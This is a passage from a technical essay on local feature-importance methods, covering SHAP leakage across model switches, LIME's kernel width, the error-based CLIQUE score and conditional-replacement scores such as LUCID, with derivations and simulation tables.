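Amoukou and Brunel generalise this calculation. They start with a six-feature function in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine the prediction on one side of a switch and $X_3$ and $X_4$ determine it on the other. Each inactive feature gets a SHAP value proportional to its distance from its mean times the probability that an observation falls on the side where that feature is active. Their theorem covers any function that is linear within each of several regions, provided that the features are independent and each region is a box defined by one interval per feature.

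Let $a_{jk}$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ in region $k$, and $A_{jk}$ the interval that the region allows for that feature. Write $P_{jk}$ for the probability that $X_j$ falls in the interval and $m_{jk}$ for its mean when it does. The SHAP value is a sum over regions, $\phi_j = \sum_k \phi_j^k$, with

$$\phi_j^k = \Big(\frac{\mathbf{1}\{x_j \in A_{jk}\}}{P_{jk}} - 1\Big)V_{jk} \;+\; a_{jk}\,(x_j - m_{jk})\,Q_{jk}.$$

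$V_{jk}$ is what region $k$ contributes to the expected prediction when only a set of features other than $j$ is known, averaged with weights over all such sets. $Q_{jk}$ is the probability that the observation belongs to region $k$, given the features in the set and feature $j$, averaged in the same way.

The first term concerns the region boundaries. If region $k$ places no restriction on feature $j$, the indicator and $P_{jk}$ both equal 1, so the term vanishes. Leakage to $X_1$ in the switching function comes from the second term. An observation outside region $k$ still has a positive $Q_{jk}$ if some of the sets omit the features that keep it out, so coefficients from regions it does not belong to enter its score. For $X_1$ in the region $x_3 > 0$, $Q$ is $(p+s)/2$, as derived above.

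Amoukou and Brunel conclude from this formula that SHAP can give importance to a feature that is both "locally irrelevant" and "globally irrelevant". They define a feature as globally important if it helps to draw a boundary between regions, so a globally irrelevant feature can still have a large coefficient in some region. In the switching function, $X_1$ is globally irrelevant by this definition, although it alone determines the prediction for a share $p$ of the sample.

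Their abstract makes the broader claim that both SHAP and LIME violate the principle that a feature should get no importance if it neither influences the model's output nor depends statistically on features that do. Its example of such a feature is one with a zero coefficient in a linear model. Their own formula contradicts the claim about SHAP. If a feature has a coefficient of zero in every region and no part in any boundary, the first term is zero because the regions do not restrict the feature, the second is zero because $a_{jk} = 0$, and the SHAP value is exactly zero at every observation. The theorem establishes a local failure, in which SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature at an observation where it is inactive, if the feature matters somewhere else.

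They also apply the result to neural networks with piecewise linear activations, such as the common ReLU. The regions of such a network are usually bounded by slanted planes rather than by the sides of boxes, so the formula does not cover them as it stands. There is separate evidence that neither boxes nor jumps are needed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, constructed several regression models with two features in which leakage coincides with a second error. The simplest, with both features uniform between −0.5 and 1.5, is

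$$\rho(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0.5,\\ x_2 - 2 & \text{if } x_1 < 0.5 \text{ and } x_2 < 0.5,\\ x_2 + 1 & \text{if } x_1 < 0.5 \text{ and } x_2 \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

At the point $(1, 1)$ the prediction is 1, and changing $x_2$ does not alter it. The expected prediction is 0.5 with no feature known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.5 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. $X_1$ therefore contributes $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ when it is added first and $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ when it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero. $X_2$ contributes $+1$ when added first and $0$ when added second, so its SHAP value is 0.5. SHAP thus assigns all the importance to $X_2$, even though $x_1 = 1$ alone fixes the prediction.

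This is worse than with the switching function, where an active feature always keeps more than half of its effect. Létoffé and colleagues chose the numbers so that the contributions would cancel, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens in fitted models. They also show that the same scores occur in a continuous model with bounded slope, and argue that they occur in arbitrarily smooth models. Using a smooth model therefore does not protect against leakage.

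### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME mixes the two sides of a switch in a different way, because the neighbourhood in which it fits its linear model can extend across the boundary. Suppose that, after weighting, the points around $x$ are normally distributed in each direction with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that the fit has no penalty. The slope for $X_1$ is then the share of the neighbourhood where $X_1$ is active:

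$$\beta_1 = \Phi\big(x_3/\tau\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $x_3 = 0$, but the LIME slope rises gradually. An inactive observation with $x_3 = -0.5$ gets a slope of 0.31 when $\tau = 1$ and 0.02 when $\tau = 0.25$. One with $x_3 = -0.1$ still gets 0.34 at the narrower width. Narrowing the neighbourhood shrinks the blurred zone without ever quite removing it. Outside the zone the slopes are close to 0 or 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so a histogram of narrow LIME slopes would show the subgroup as a separate peak, which the SHAP histogram does not.

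However, when the neighbourhood is narrow, the LIME slope of the switching variable $X_3$ is almost zero at an observation well away from the boundary. Small changes in $x_3$ do not affect the prediction there, although a larger change would make it depend on $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. LIME with a small width can show that the effect of $X_1$ is confined to part of the sample, but finding out which part requires comparing observations.

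The standard software for tables of numbers does something coarser than fitting slopes. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure. LIME cuts each feature into four bins at its quartiles. For every artificial point it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside it. It then replaces each value with a 1 if it is in the same bin as the observation's own value and a 0 if it is not, and fits a linear model to these zeros and ones. The weight of a point depends only on how many of its values are in a different bin:

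$$\pi = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\text{number of differing bins}}{2\nu^2}\Big).$$

The kernel width $\nu$ plays the same role as $\tau$. *Green LIME* (2025) gives the software's default as $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, while Garreau and von Luxburg give $\sqrt{0.75d}$, but the difference hardly matters here.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived an exact formula for the coefficients when the number of artificial points is large and the fit has no penalty. When the width is large as well, the coefficient of feature $j$ with four bins becomes

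$$\beta_j = \tfrac{4}{3}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the observation's bin}\big] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Big).$$

The switching variable does not appear in this expression unless it is feature $j$. For the switching function, the coefficient of $X_1$ is $\tfrac{4}{3}p$ times the average of $x_1$ in the observation's bin, so it is the same for an active and an inactive observation with similar values of $x_1$. In this limit, LIME gives an average effect of $X_1$ that depends on the observation only through its value of $x_1$.

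Their general formula shows how narrowing the kernel changes this. Suppose the model has ten features but uses only the three, and the switch is at the median of $X_3$. The score of $X_1$ is the difference between the average of $x_1$ in the observation's bin and its average in the other bins, times a multiplier. The multiplier would be 1 for active and 0 for inactive observations if LIME separated them perfectly. The last column is the total weight of 5,000 artificial points, the software's default number. A point has weight 1 if it falls in the same bin as the observation on every feature.

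| Kernel width $\nu$ | Multiplier where active | Multiplier where inactive | Total weight of 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.51 | 0.49 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | about 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

At the default width, an active and an inactive observation get practically the same score. At a width of 0.3 the multipliers are almost perfect, but the combined weight of the 5,000 points is less than a hundredth of the weight of one matching point. The software also applies a small penalty to the size of the coefficients, which makes no difference at the default width but would pull every score towards zero at 0.3. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise note that for widths below 1 the number of points needed grows quickly with the number of features, and that their result is hard to use in practice beyond about ten features.

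Two observations whose values all fall in the same bins get the same LIME scores, apart from sampling noise, whatever the kernel width. If $X_1$ is active only for the 5% of people with the highest $x_3$, the top quartile contains four inactive people for each active one, and default LIME cannot separate them. Ten bins would not be enough either, because half the people in the top bin would still be inactive.

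Experiments confirm that the width matters. An appendix to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* reports a simulation in which one feature matters only if another exceeds a threshold. Widths ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between observations, and LIME recovered the structure more clearly at the smaller ones. On the switching function itself, with a random forest fitted to slightly noisy data, both SHAP and default LIME gave $X_1$ non-zero scores where it was inactive. Amoukou and Brunel fitted a random forest to data on 1,000 German loan applicants and found that a fifth of the LIME coefficients changed sign when they doubled the width. The correct signs are unknown for these applicants, so the comparison can't show which width is better.

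In another test, they applied LIME to their six-feature function and reported non-zero coefficients for $X_1$ and $X_3$. They described $X_3$ as a feature not used locally, but they had set the coefficients of both features to zero on both sides of the switch, so the model never used either. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives such features a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the reported settings are right, the non-zero scores are more likely to be noise than leakage, so the derivation above is better evidence that LIME leaks.

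There is no agreed way to choose the width. *Green LIME* recommends a small width for a highly non-linear model, but says a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible to specify when the model's shape is unknown. Not knowing the shape is the usual reason for running LIME. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 artificial points per observation and sets the width to 0.1 "to preserve locality". This width is far below the usual default, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the software measures distance differently.

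Several variants are meant to remove the guesswork, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes two of them. OptiLIME searches for the width that best combines a close fit with stable results over repeated runs. Its criteria do not include whether an inactive feature gets a score of zero, and the demand for stability favours wide neighbourhoods. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so it draws points near the observation instead of drawing them everywhere and then discarding most of them through tiny weights. This addresses the problem in the last column of the table, but someone still has to decide how close the points should be.

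### Whether leakage is an error

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, which covers both sides of the switch, and not to measure what happens when one feature changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that asking which of two disagreeing attribution methods is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because the methods start from different references and satisfy different axioms. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, which proposes a competing score, agrees that non-zero values at inactive observations are "not inherently a flaw".

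An interventional SHAP value averages comparisons between the observation and each member of a reference sample. For the switching function, when an inactive observation is compared with another inactive one, $X_1$ gets zero because it affects neither prediction. When it is compared with an active observation whose value is $r_1$, $X_1$ gets $(x_1 - r_1)/2$, half of the difference it would make on the active side. A share $p$ of the comparisons are of this second kind, and they contribute the leakage of $p\,x_1/2$ to the average. This is a reasonable answer to why the prediction differs from that of a typical member of the whole sample, since many members are on the other side of the switch.

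Critics object that users were promised something else. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes early proponents of Shapley values as saying that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. This is true if "no influence" means no contribution to any set of features, but few readers of a SHAP chart would take it that way. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé blame the value function rather than the Shapley formula and propose a logic-based replacement that considers whether a set of features is enough to determine the prediction. The same three researchers argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that the lack of rigour is especially serious in high-stakes uses.

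A value function of that kind would stop the leakage. Suppose it equals 1 for a set that fixes the prediction and 0 for any other set. At an inactive observation of the switching function, only sets containing both $x_2$ and $x_3$ fix the prediction. Adding $X_1$ to a set never changes the set's value, so $X_1$ gets zero. $X_2$ and $X_3$ get one half each whether $x_2$ is 0.1 or 10, so the scores no longer measure the size or direction of an effect. An analyst could still use them to find the active observations.

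The defenders are right that leakage is not a miscalculation. But their defense implies that a non-zero SHAP value is no evidence that the feature affects the prediction for that observation, which is the main thing someone looking for a subgroup effect needs to know. A reference sample containing only observations on the same side of the switch as the one being explained would help, because $X_1$ would then get exactly $x_1$ where it is active and zero where it is not. But the analyst would have to know the switching variable and its threshold beforehand. Amoukou and Brunel try to avoid this requirement with R-LOCO, which groups the observations by their LOCO scores and then computes importance within each group.

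## The same effect scored by prediction error

SHAP leaks because it averages over the switching variable, and default LIME leaks because its neighbourhood covers both sides of the switch. A score that changes one feature and keeps all the others at the observation's own values avoids both problems. CLIQUE is such a score, measured in prediction error. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues introduced it in *Model agnostic local variable importance for locally dependent relationships* (2024), whose journal version is *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2026). "Conditional" in the name means that one feature's importance can depend on the value of another, not that CLIQUE uses conditional replacement.

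### Computing the score

For observation $i$ and feature $j$, the CLIQUE value is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f^{(-i)}(t_m, x^{(i)}_{-j}),\ y^{(i)}\big) - L\big(f^{(-i)}(x^{(i)}),\ y^{(i)}\big),$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_M$ are quantiles of the feature, $L$ is the loss and $f^{(-i)}$ is a model trained without observation $i$. The computation has four steps:

1. Choose the model's settings by cross-validation. Then divide the data into five folds and train five models with those settings, each on four of the folds.
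2. Predict each observation with the model that did not train on it, and record the error.
3. Set feature $j$ to its first quantile in every observation, predict again with the same models, and record the change in error. Do the same for the other quantiles.
4. Average the $M$ changes for each observation, and repeat for the next feature.

The R package for *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* uses five folds, 25 quantiles and absolute error by default. Apart from the cross-validation, the score is the row mean in Casalicchio and colleagues' table of replacements, computed over 25 quantiles instead of all $n$ sampled values. For 1,030 observations and eight features, using 25 quantiles reduces the number of new predictions from 8.5 million to about 206,000.

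### Why an inactive feature scores zero

Suppose changing feature $j$ does not change the prediction for observation $i$, so that $f^{(-i)}(t_m, x^{(i)}_{-j}) = f^{(-i)}(x^{(i)})$ for every $m$. Then all $M$ losses in the sum equal the original loss, and $V_{ij} = 0$.

This holds for any loss and any outcome, even if the prediction is badly wrong. The score is zero because the switching variable is held fixed, as in the prediction-based permutation score, not because this score measures error.

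A fitted random forest satisfies the condition only approximately. For the switching function, the prediction should not depend on $x_1$ where $x_3 \le 0$. But each tree is grown on a random sample of the observations, with a random subset of the features available at each split. Some trees split on $x_1$ before $x_3$, and few split on $x_3$ at exactly zero. The average over the trees therefore still depends slightly on $x_1$ there, especially near the boundary.

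If the model is exactly right, the outcome has no noise, and $X_1$ is uniform between −1 and 1, then the score of an active observation is its mean distance from the replacement values. With many quantiles and absolute error, this distance is $(1 + x_1^2)/2$, which lies between 0.5 and 1. A histogram of the scores therefore has a spike at zero for the inactive observations and a separate group above 0.5 for the active ones. The SHAP values of active and inactive observations overlap, so their histogram has no such gap.

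The variation between 0.5 and 1 does not indicate a further subgroup, since $X_1$ has the same slope at every active observation. Wagner, in *Partial and Individual Permutation Feature Importance*, found a similar pattern in a random forest fitted to data without any interaction. The error-based importance of a normally distributed feature was lowest near its mean and rose towards both extremes, because replacing an extreme value changes it more on average. Wagner suggests treating this shape as a baseline and interpreting only departures from it. Squared error strengthens the pattern. For the switching function, it gives $x_1^2 + 1/3$, which is four times as high at the edges as in the centre, compared with twice as high for absolute error.

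CLIQUE also does not measure the direction of an effect. In the simulation with slopes of +5 and −5, the score of $X_2$ would be $2.5(1 + x_2^2)$ in both halves of the sample, so it would not show that the slope changes sign.

### What the outcome adds

The reason to measure error is that it depends on the data as well as on the model. Suppose that in one group of observations the outcome has slope $b$ in a feature, while the model has slope $c$. The feature has variance $v$ and is independent of the other features and of the noise. With squared loss, the average scores in the group are

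$$\underbrace{2c^2v}_{\text{prediction-based}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{2bc\,v}_{\text{error-based}}.$$

Suppose a model does not capture the switch and gives $X_1$ a slope of 0.5 for everyone. Its average prediction-based score is $0.5v$ in both groups. Its average error-based score is $v$ in the group where the true slope of $X_1$ is 1, and zero in the group where it is 0. Error-based scores can therefore detect a subgroup effect in the data that the model has not learned.

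That second zero is an average, and individual scores scatter on both sides of it because changing $x_1$ does change this model's predictions. The result requires the noise in an observation's outcome to be independent of the model that predicts it, which is why CLIQUE uses models that were not trained on that observation. According to the package manual, scores computed on training data may reflect overfitting.

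Because CLIQUE uses the observed outcome, noise in that outcome affects the score. For example, an active observation with $x_1 = -0.5$ might have an outcome of 1.5. The correct model predicts −0.5, an error of 2, while the replacement values give an average error of 1.5. The score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, even though the feature has its full effect on the prediction. A low or negative CLIQUE value for one observation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is inactive there.

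### Quantiles or random values

With random replacement, two observations with the same features can get different scores. At $x_1 = 0$ in the switching function, the mean distance to 25 randomly drawn values is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06. A quantile grid removes this variation because it gives every observation the same replacements. The choice hardly matters at inactive observations, where no replacement changes the error.

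Bladen and colleagues compared the two approaches for various values of $M$. Wherever the feature was active, the scores from random replacement varied much more. The average CLIQUE score stabilized once $M$ reached 15 or 20. A grid that includes both ends of the range should produce some bias at small $M$. The mean distance from zero is 0.6 for five evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 and 0.52 for 25, while the correct value is 0.5.

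Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy of CLIQUE and random permutation on the switching function, with normally distributed features and a known model, so there was no fitting error. The mean squared difference from the exact permutation score was 0.001 for CLIQUE and 0.008 for random permutation. In a simulation with correlated features, both errors exceeded 4.

### Simulations with known inactive regions

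Bladen and colleagues ran three simulations in which they knew where each feature was inactive. They repeated each one 50 times, using 400 observations and independent features distributed uniformly between −1 and 1.

In the AND gate, the outcome is 1 if $v_1$ and $v_2$ both exceed −1/3, and 0 otherwise, so $v_1$ is inactive where $v_2$ is below −1/3. In the Corners data, the outcome is 1 if $v_1 > 0$ and $|v_2| > 1/4$, so $v_1$ is inactive where $|v_2| \le 1/4$ and $v_2$ is inactive where $v_1$ is negative. The regression switch is the switching function with an unused fourth feature and a little noise. The fitted model is a neural network for the Corners data and a random forest for each of the other two.

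To compare methods, they divided each method's scores by its largest absolute score. The table gives the mean absolute value of the scaled scores at inactive observations, where a perfect result is zero.

| Simulation | LIME | SHAP | Individual conditional importance | CLIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate, $v_1$ | 0.411 | 0.232 | 0.418 | 0.009 |
| Corners, $v_1$ | 0.867 | 0.358 | 0.528 | 0.037 |
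| Corners, $v_2$ | 0.599 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.010 |
| Regression switch, $v_1$ | 0.280 | 0.168 | 0.388 | 0.043 |

The SHAP error of 0.168 for the regression switch closely matches the formula derived above. Under that formula, an inactive observation has a SHAP value of $0.25x_1$, with a mean magnitude of 0.125, and the largest active value is 0.75, which gives a ratio of $0.125/0.75 \approx 0.167$. The error is therefore leakage in correctly computed SHAP values, and estimating them more accurately would not reduce it. CLIQUE's error of 0.043 has a different cause, since its score would be zero if the forest were exactly invariant.

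CLIQUE's smaller error in the AND gate may be partly due to the type of outcome. For classification, the package by default counts only whether the predicted class is correct, so a slight change in the forest's votes usually leaves the error unchanged. The AND gate also shows how active observations can produce several peaks. An active observation with $v_1$ below −1/3 changes class for two-thirds of the replacement values, and one with $v_1$ above −1/3 changes for only a third. With a perfect model, the scores of $v_1$ would therefore peak at 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and only the peak at 0 would correspond to the inactive region.

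The non-zero scores for individual conditional importance where the scored feature is inactive are puzzling. As Casalicchio and colleagues define it, this method also replaces only the scored feature, so the invariance proof applies to it. The R package that computes it, *featureImportance*, likewise permutes the feature of interest. But Bladen and colleagues describe the method as permuting all the other features, which would explain the non-zero scores. Their variant of CLIQUE with random replacement is much closer to the original definition, and it gave scores of practically zero in the inactive regions in the 2024 experiments.

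Casalicchio and colleagues also tested their score on a switch. In their simulation, $X_1$ has a slope of 11 when a binary feature is 0 and a slope of 1 when it is 1, and $X_2$ has the reverse. The two features had almost equal global importance. The local scores of $X_1$ averaged 152.49 in the group where its slope is 11 and 1.26 in the other group. The ratio of these averages is about 121, the square of the ratio of the slopes, because they used squared error. The value of 0.388 for the regression switch is therefore not good evidence against their method.

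### How much the comparison proves

Bladen and colleagues chose the criterion themselves, and they designed CLIQUE to give inactive features scores of zero. They say the comparison should not be read as a general ranking of methods. They ran the other methods at or close to their default settings, although LIME recovers such structure better with a narrower kernel.

Dividing by the largest score makes each result depend on a single observation, but this does not explain CLIQUE's advantage over SHAP. For the regression switch, the average magnitude of SHAP values at inactive observations is a third of that at active ones. For CLIQUE, the ratio is roughly 6%, if its active scores follow the formula $(1 + x_1^2)/2$.

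A more serious limitation is that the criterion counts only false positives. A method could do well on it and still rank the active observations arbitrarily. The noise in the regression switch had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.58 for the outcome, so the test barely examined sensitivity to noise, the main weakness of error-based scores. The plots show clearly positive CLIQUE values for active observations, but they come from the same nearly noiseless data.

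### A switch among 101 features

A larger simulation had 1,000 observations, 100 normal features with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and a binary switch $z$:

$$y = 3z\sum_{k=1}^{5} v_k \;+\; 3(1-z)\sum_{k=6}^{10} v_k \;+\; \varepsilon.$$

The first five features drive the outcome when $z$ is 1, and the next five drive it when $z$ is 0.

Bladen and colleagues fitted a neural network with three folds and compared the scores of $v_1$ and $v_6$ between the two values of $z$. CLIQUE's scores were higher for $v_1$ when $z = 1$ and for $v_6$ when $z = 0$, which is correct. LIME's scores for both variables were higher when $z = 1$, and SHAP's differed negligibly. CLIQUE's scores were also correct when the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.25 or zero and when they gave $z$ an effect of its own. At a correlation of 0.25, LIME's scores were correct too, but more variable.

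Leakage cannot explain the SHAP result. For the true function, the interventional SHAP value of $v_1$ is $2.25v_1$ when $z = 1$ and $0.75v_1$ when $z = 0$, whatever the correlation among the features. The SHAP values of $v_1$ should therefore have been three times as spread out when $z = 1$ as when $z = 0$. Either the SHAP values were poorly approximated or the network had not learned much of the switch.

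The second possibility would also explain why CLIQUE succeeded. If the network had given all ten features a slope of 1.5, SHAP values would have the same spread in both groups, but the average error-based score of $v_1$, using squared loss, would still be 6.75 when $z = 1$ and 2.25 when $z = 0$. The experiment used absolute loss, so these numbers are only a guide. ICE curves for $v_1$ would show whether this happened, because they would then have the same slope in both groups. If they did, the subgroup effect that CLIQUE found would exist in the data but not in the model, and the SHAP values would have described the model correctly.

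### Cement and the age of concrete

Bladen and colleagues' regression example with real data uses 1,030 concrete mixes. The outcome is compressive strength, and the features are the amounts of seven ingredients and the age of the concrete, from 1 to 365 days. A random forest relied most on age and cement. The partial dependence curve for cement rose steadily, but the curve for age rose quickly and levelled off between 50 and 100 days. So they asked whether the importance of cement changes with age, and divided the mixes at 75 days.

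The mean CLIQUE value of cement was 1.68 times as high in the younger mixes as in the older ones. For the mean absolute SHAP value the ratio was 1.36, and LIME and individual conditional importance showed little difference between the groups. The true ratio is unknown, so the larger contrast is not necessarily the more accurate one. But leakage could account for the gap between CLIQUE and SHAP. If the SHAP magnitudes are proportional to the slopes, the correction for leakage described earlier raises the ratio from 1.36 to between 1.72 and 2.13, depending on the share of young mixes. The calculation is rough because it assumes independent features and the same distribution of cement in both groups.

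CLIQUE's scores also depend on the distribution of cement. They rise towards the extremes of a feature, so younger mixes with unusually high or low cement contents would score higher even if cement had the same effect at every age. Comparing mixes with similar cement contents, or plotting the scores against cement separately for each age group, would show how much of the 1.68 is due to age.

The scores also differed between individual mixes. For one mix, cement had the highest CLIQUE value in the whole dataset. For another, CLIQUE ranked water clearly first, while the other methods emphasised age or cement. These differences could reflect local effects, but an error-based score for a single mix also includes the noise in its measured strength.

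In this example, Bladen and colleagues proposed the subgroup after seeing the partial dependence curves, not by finding it in the local scores. They then used the scores to compare cement's importance on either side of their chosen cut-off. A different cut-off would have given a different ratio.

Wagner instead uses the scores to find the boundary, by fitting a decision tree with a single split that predicts one feature's local importance from the other features. In a simulation where the slope of $x_2$ doubled for values above 2, but only if a binary feature $x_3$ was 0, the tree correctly split on $x_3$. On the Boston housing data, it split the importance of the lower-status population share by distance to employment centres. The same procedure could have been used to find an age at which to divide the concrete mixes. However, a tree forced to make one split will do so even when the subgroups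 don't really differ, so the difference in importance needs to be confirmed on observations that weren't used to choose the split.

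## When features are correlated

CLIQUE and the permutation score replace one feature's value with values from anywhere in the sample and leave the observation's other features unchanged. When features are correlated, this creates rows unlike any in the data. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives the examples of people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy status makes a model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

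Permuting a feature that is correlated with another can produce rows where no nearby training data constrain the model's prediction. In a simulation by Hooker and Mentch, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked this pair above the other three, and frequently above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking was correct for a linear regression.

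They explain the result with a smaller case, in which the outcome depends on $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ is strongly correlated with it. Both features run from 0 to 1, so the data lie along a diagonal. Changing $x_2$ can move a row from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a corner with no data. Some trees in the forest base their prediction there on rows with a low $x_1$, and others on rows with a high $x_2$, where $x_1$ is also high. The forest's prediction therefore changes, and $x_2$ gets importance although it has no effect on the outcome.

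Extrapolation should also inflate some local scores more than others, because a row at the end of the diagonal can land deep in an empty corner, while a row in the middle stays closer to the data. This uneven inflation can look like a subgroup effect. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation importance unreliable, but an analyst who finds that it has still needs another score.

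### Drawing plausible replacements

LUCID, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses conditional replacement. It draws the new value from the feature's distribution among observations with the same values of all the other features:

$$C_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(X'_j,\ x_{-j}) - f(x)\big)^2\Big], \qquad X'_j \sim P\big(X_j \mid X_{-j} = x_{-j}\big).$$

Only the source of the replacements differs from the permutation score, and when the features are independent the two scores are equal.

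Estimating the conditional distribution is the hard part, because few observations share the same values of the other features. Wang and colleagues use a Bayesian model made of many small trees, which lets the centre, spread and shape of the distribution vary with the other features. They fit it on four-fifths of the data, draw 1,000 replacement values for each observation in the remaining fifth, and average the squared changes in the prediction.

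The mean squared distance of a random quantity from a fixed number is its variance plus the squared distance of its mean from that number. Applied to the predictions after replacement, this gives

$$C_j(x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(X'_j, x_{-j})\big]}_{\text{dispersion}} + \underbrace{\Big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X'_j, x_{-j})\big]\Big)^2}_{\text{displacement}}.$$

Dispersion measures how much the prediction varies over the plausible values of the feature. Displacement measures how unusual the actual prediction is among the predictions at those values. The expectation in the displacement term is the best approximation to the model's output that doesn't use feature $j$, so displacement is exactly the squared local LOCO score computed without the outcome.

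In each of the three wheat fields with equal effects of rain, the permutation score is 0.67 higher than the LOCO score, and this difference is the dispersion. It is the same in all three fields because dispersion depends on an observation's other features, not on its value of the feature being scored. If the features are independent, two observations can therefore differ in dispersion only if that feature interacts with another one. Their full scores can differ without an interaction, because displacement varies with the feature's own value.

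Averaged over the population, the two terms are equal, so global LUCID is twice global LOCO. For a single observation, the two terms can differ enough to change the ranking of features. Wang and colleagues constructed a model that predicts $x_1$, plus 20 when $x_2$ is among its most extreme 2% of values. For an ordinary observation, the LUCID score of $X_2$ is $0.02 \times 400 = 8$, of which displacement is only 0.16, so the LOCO score barely reflects the possible jump of 20. The two scores ranked the features differently for 67% of the population.

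### Three functions worked by hand

The switching function with independent standard normal features needs no conditional distribution. Where $X_1$ is active, a replacement changes the prediction by $X'_1 - x_1$. The dispersion is 1 and the displacement $x_1^2$, so

$$C_1(x) = \begin{cases} x_1^2 + 1 & \text{where } X_1 \text{ is active},\\ 0 & \text{where it is inactive}.\end{cases}$$

No score lies between 0 and 1, so a histogram has a gap between the groups. Displacement alone, and hence LOCO, would leave no gap, because an active observation with $x_1$ near zero has a displacement near zero. The global scores of all three features equal 1, so the switch cannot be detected from them.

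Now let the model be $f(x) = x_1$, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Given $x_2$, the first feature has mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. Hence

$$C_1(x) = 1 - \rho^2 + (x_1 - \rho x_2)^2,$$

which averages $2(1-\rho^2)$. Marginal replacement, which draws from the whole sample, gives $1 + x_1^2$, with an average of 2 whatever the correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ the conditional average is 0.38. An observation with $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ scores 5 under marginal replacement but only 0.23 under conditional replacement, since a high $x_1$ is what one would expect from its $x_2$.

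The same correlation narrows the gap between the two groups' scores in the switching function. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have correlation $\rho$ and the switch is independent of both, the lowest score in the active group falls from 1 to $1 - \rho^2$, or 0.19 at $\rho = 0.9$. Small estimation errors could then make the groups hard to separate.

In the third example the features are uncorrelated but still dependent. $X_2$ is standard normal, and $X_1$ has mean zero and standard deviation $|x_2|$. The model is again $f(x) = x_1$, and the correct score is

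$$C_1(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2.$$

A common shortcut, which fails here, is to predict $X_1$ from the other features, shuffle the residuals across the whole sample, and add them back to the predictions. The prediction is always zero and the pooled residuals have variance 1, so the score becomes $x_1^2 + 1$. Since $X_2^2$ also averages 1, the correct score and the shortcut's score both have a global average of 2. But the shortcut's local error is $1 - x_2^2$, whose mean square is 2.

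A correct global average therefore does not show that the local scores are correct. An observation with $x_1 = x_2 = 0.1$ should score 0.02 but scores 1.01. The error is still modest compared with the variance of the correct scores, which is 14, because the shortcut gets the $x_1^2$ term right. Wang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in this example is at least 2 whenever all observations share one pool of replacements.

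*Disentangled Feature Importance* notes that shuffling residuals is valid when the feature equals a function of the others plus noise that is independent of them, as it does for jointly normal features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) extend the approach by converting each feature to a normal scale before shuffling and converting the replacements back afterwards. For two features between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, ordinary residual shuffling still produced some values outside that range, while the transformed version produced none. However, the transformation does not solve the problem of changing spread.

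### Accuracy in five simulations

Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of generating replacements on known functions, with 5,000 observations each. The table gives the mean squared difference between the estimated and correct LUCID scores of $X_1$. In the fourth simulation, $X_1$ is centred on +2 if $X_2$ and $X_3$ have opposite signs and on −2 otherwise. The fifth is the model with the jump of 20, in which the variance of $X_1$ also doubles where $x_2$ is positive. The last row can be derived by hand from the definitions.

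| Replacements | Switching function | Correlation of 0.9 | Changing spread | Opposite signs | Rare jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.066 |
| Adversarial random forest | 0.144 | 0.005 | 0.454 | 1.298 | 0.185 |
| Shuffling within tree-based subgroups | 0.008 | 0.015 | 1.173 | 83.329 | 0.036 |
| Pooled residuals | 0.590 | 0.011 | 2.685 | 1.809 | 0.849 |
| Pooled residuals, normal scale | 0.543 | 0.011 | 2.485 | 4.315 | 0.851 |
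| CLIQUE | 0.001 | 4.460 | 2.060 | 83.673 | 0.251 |
| Random permutation | 0.008 | 4.431 | 2.065 | 83.135 | 0.269 |
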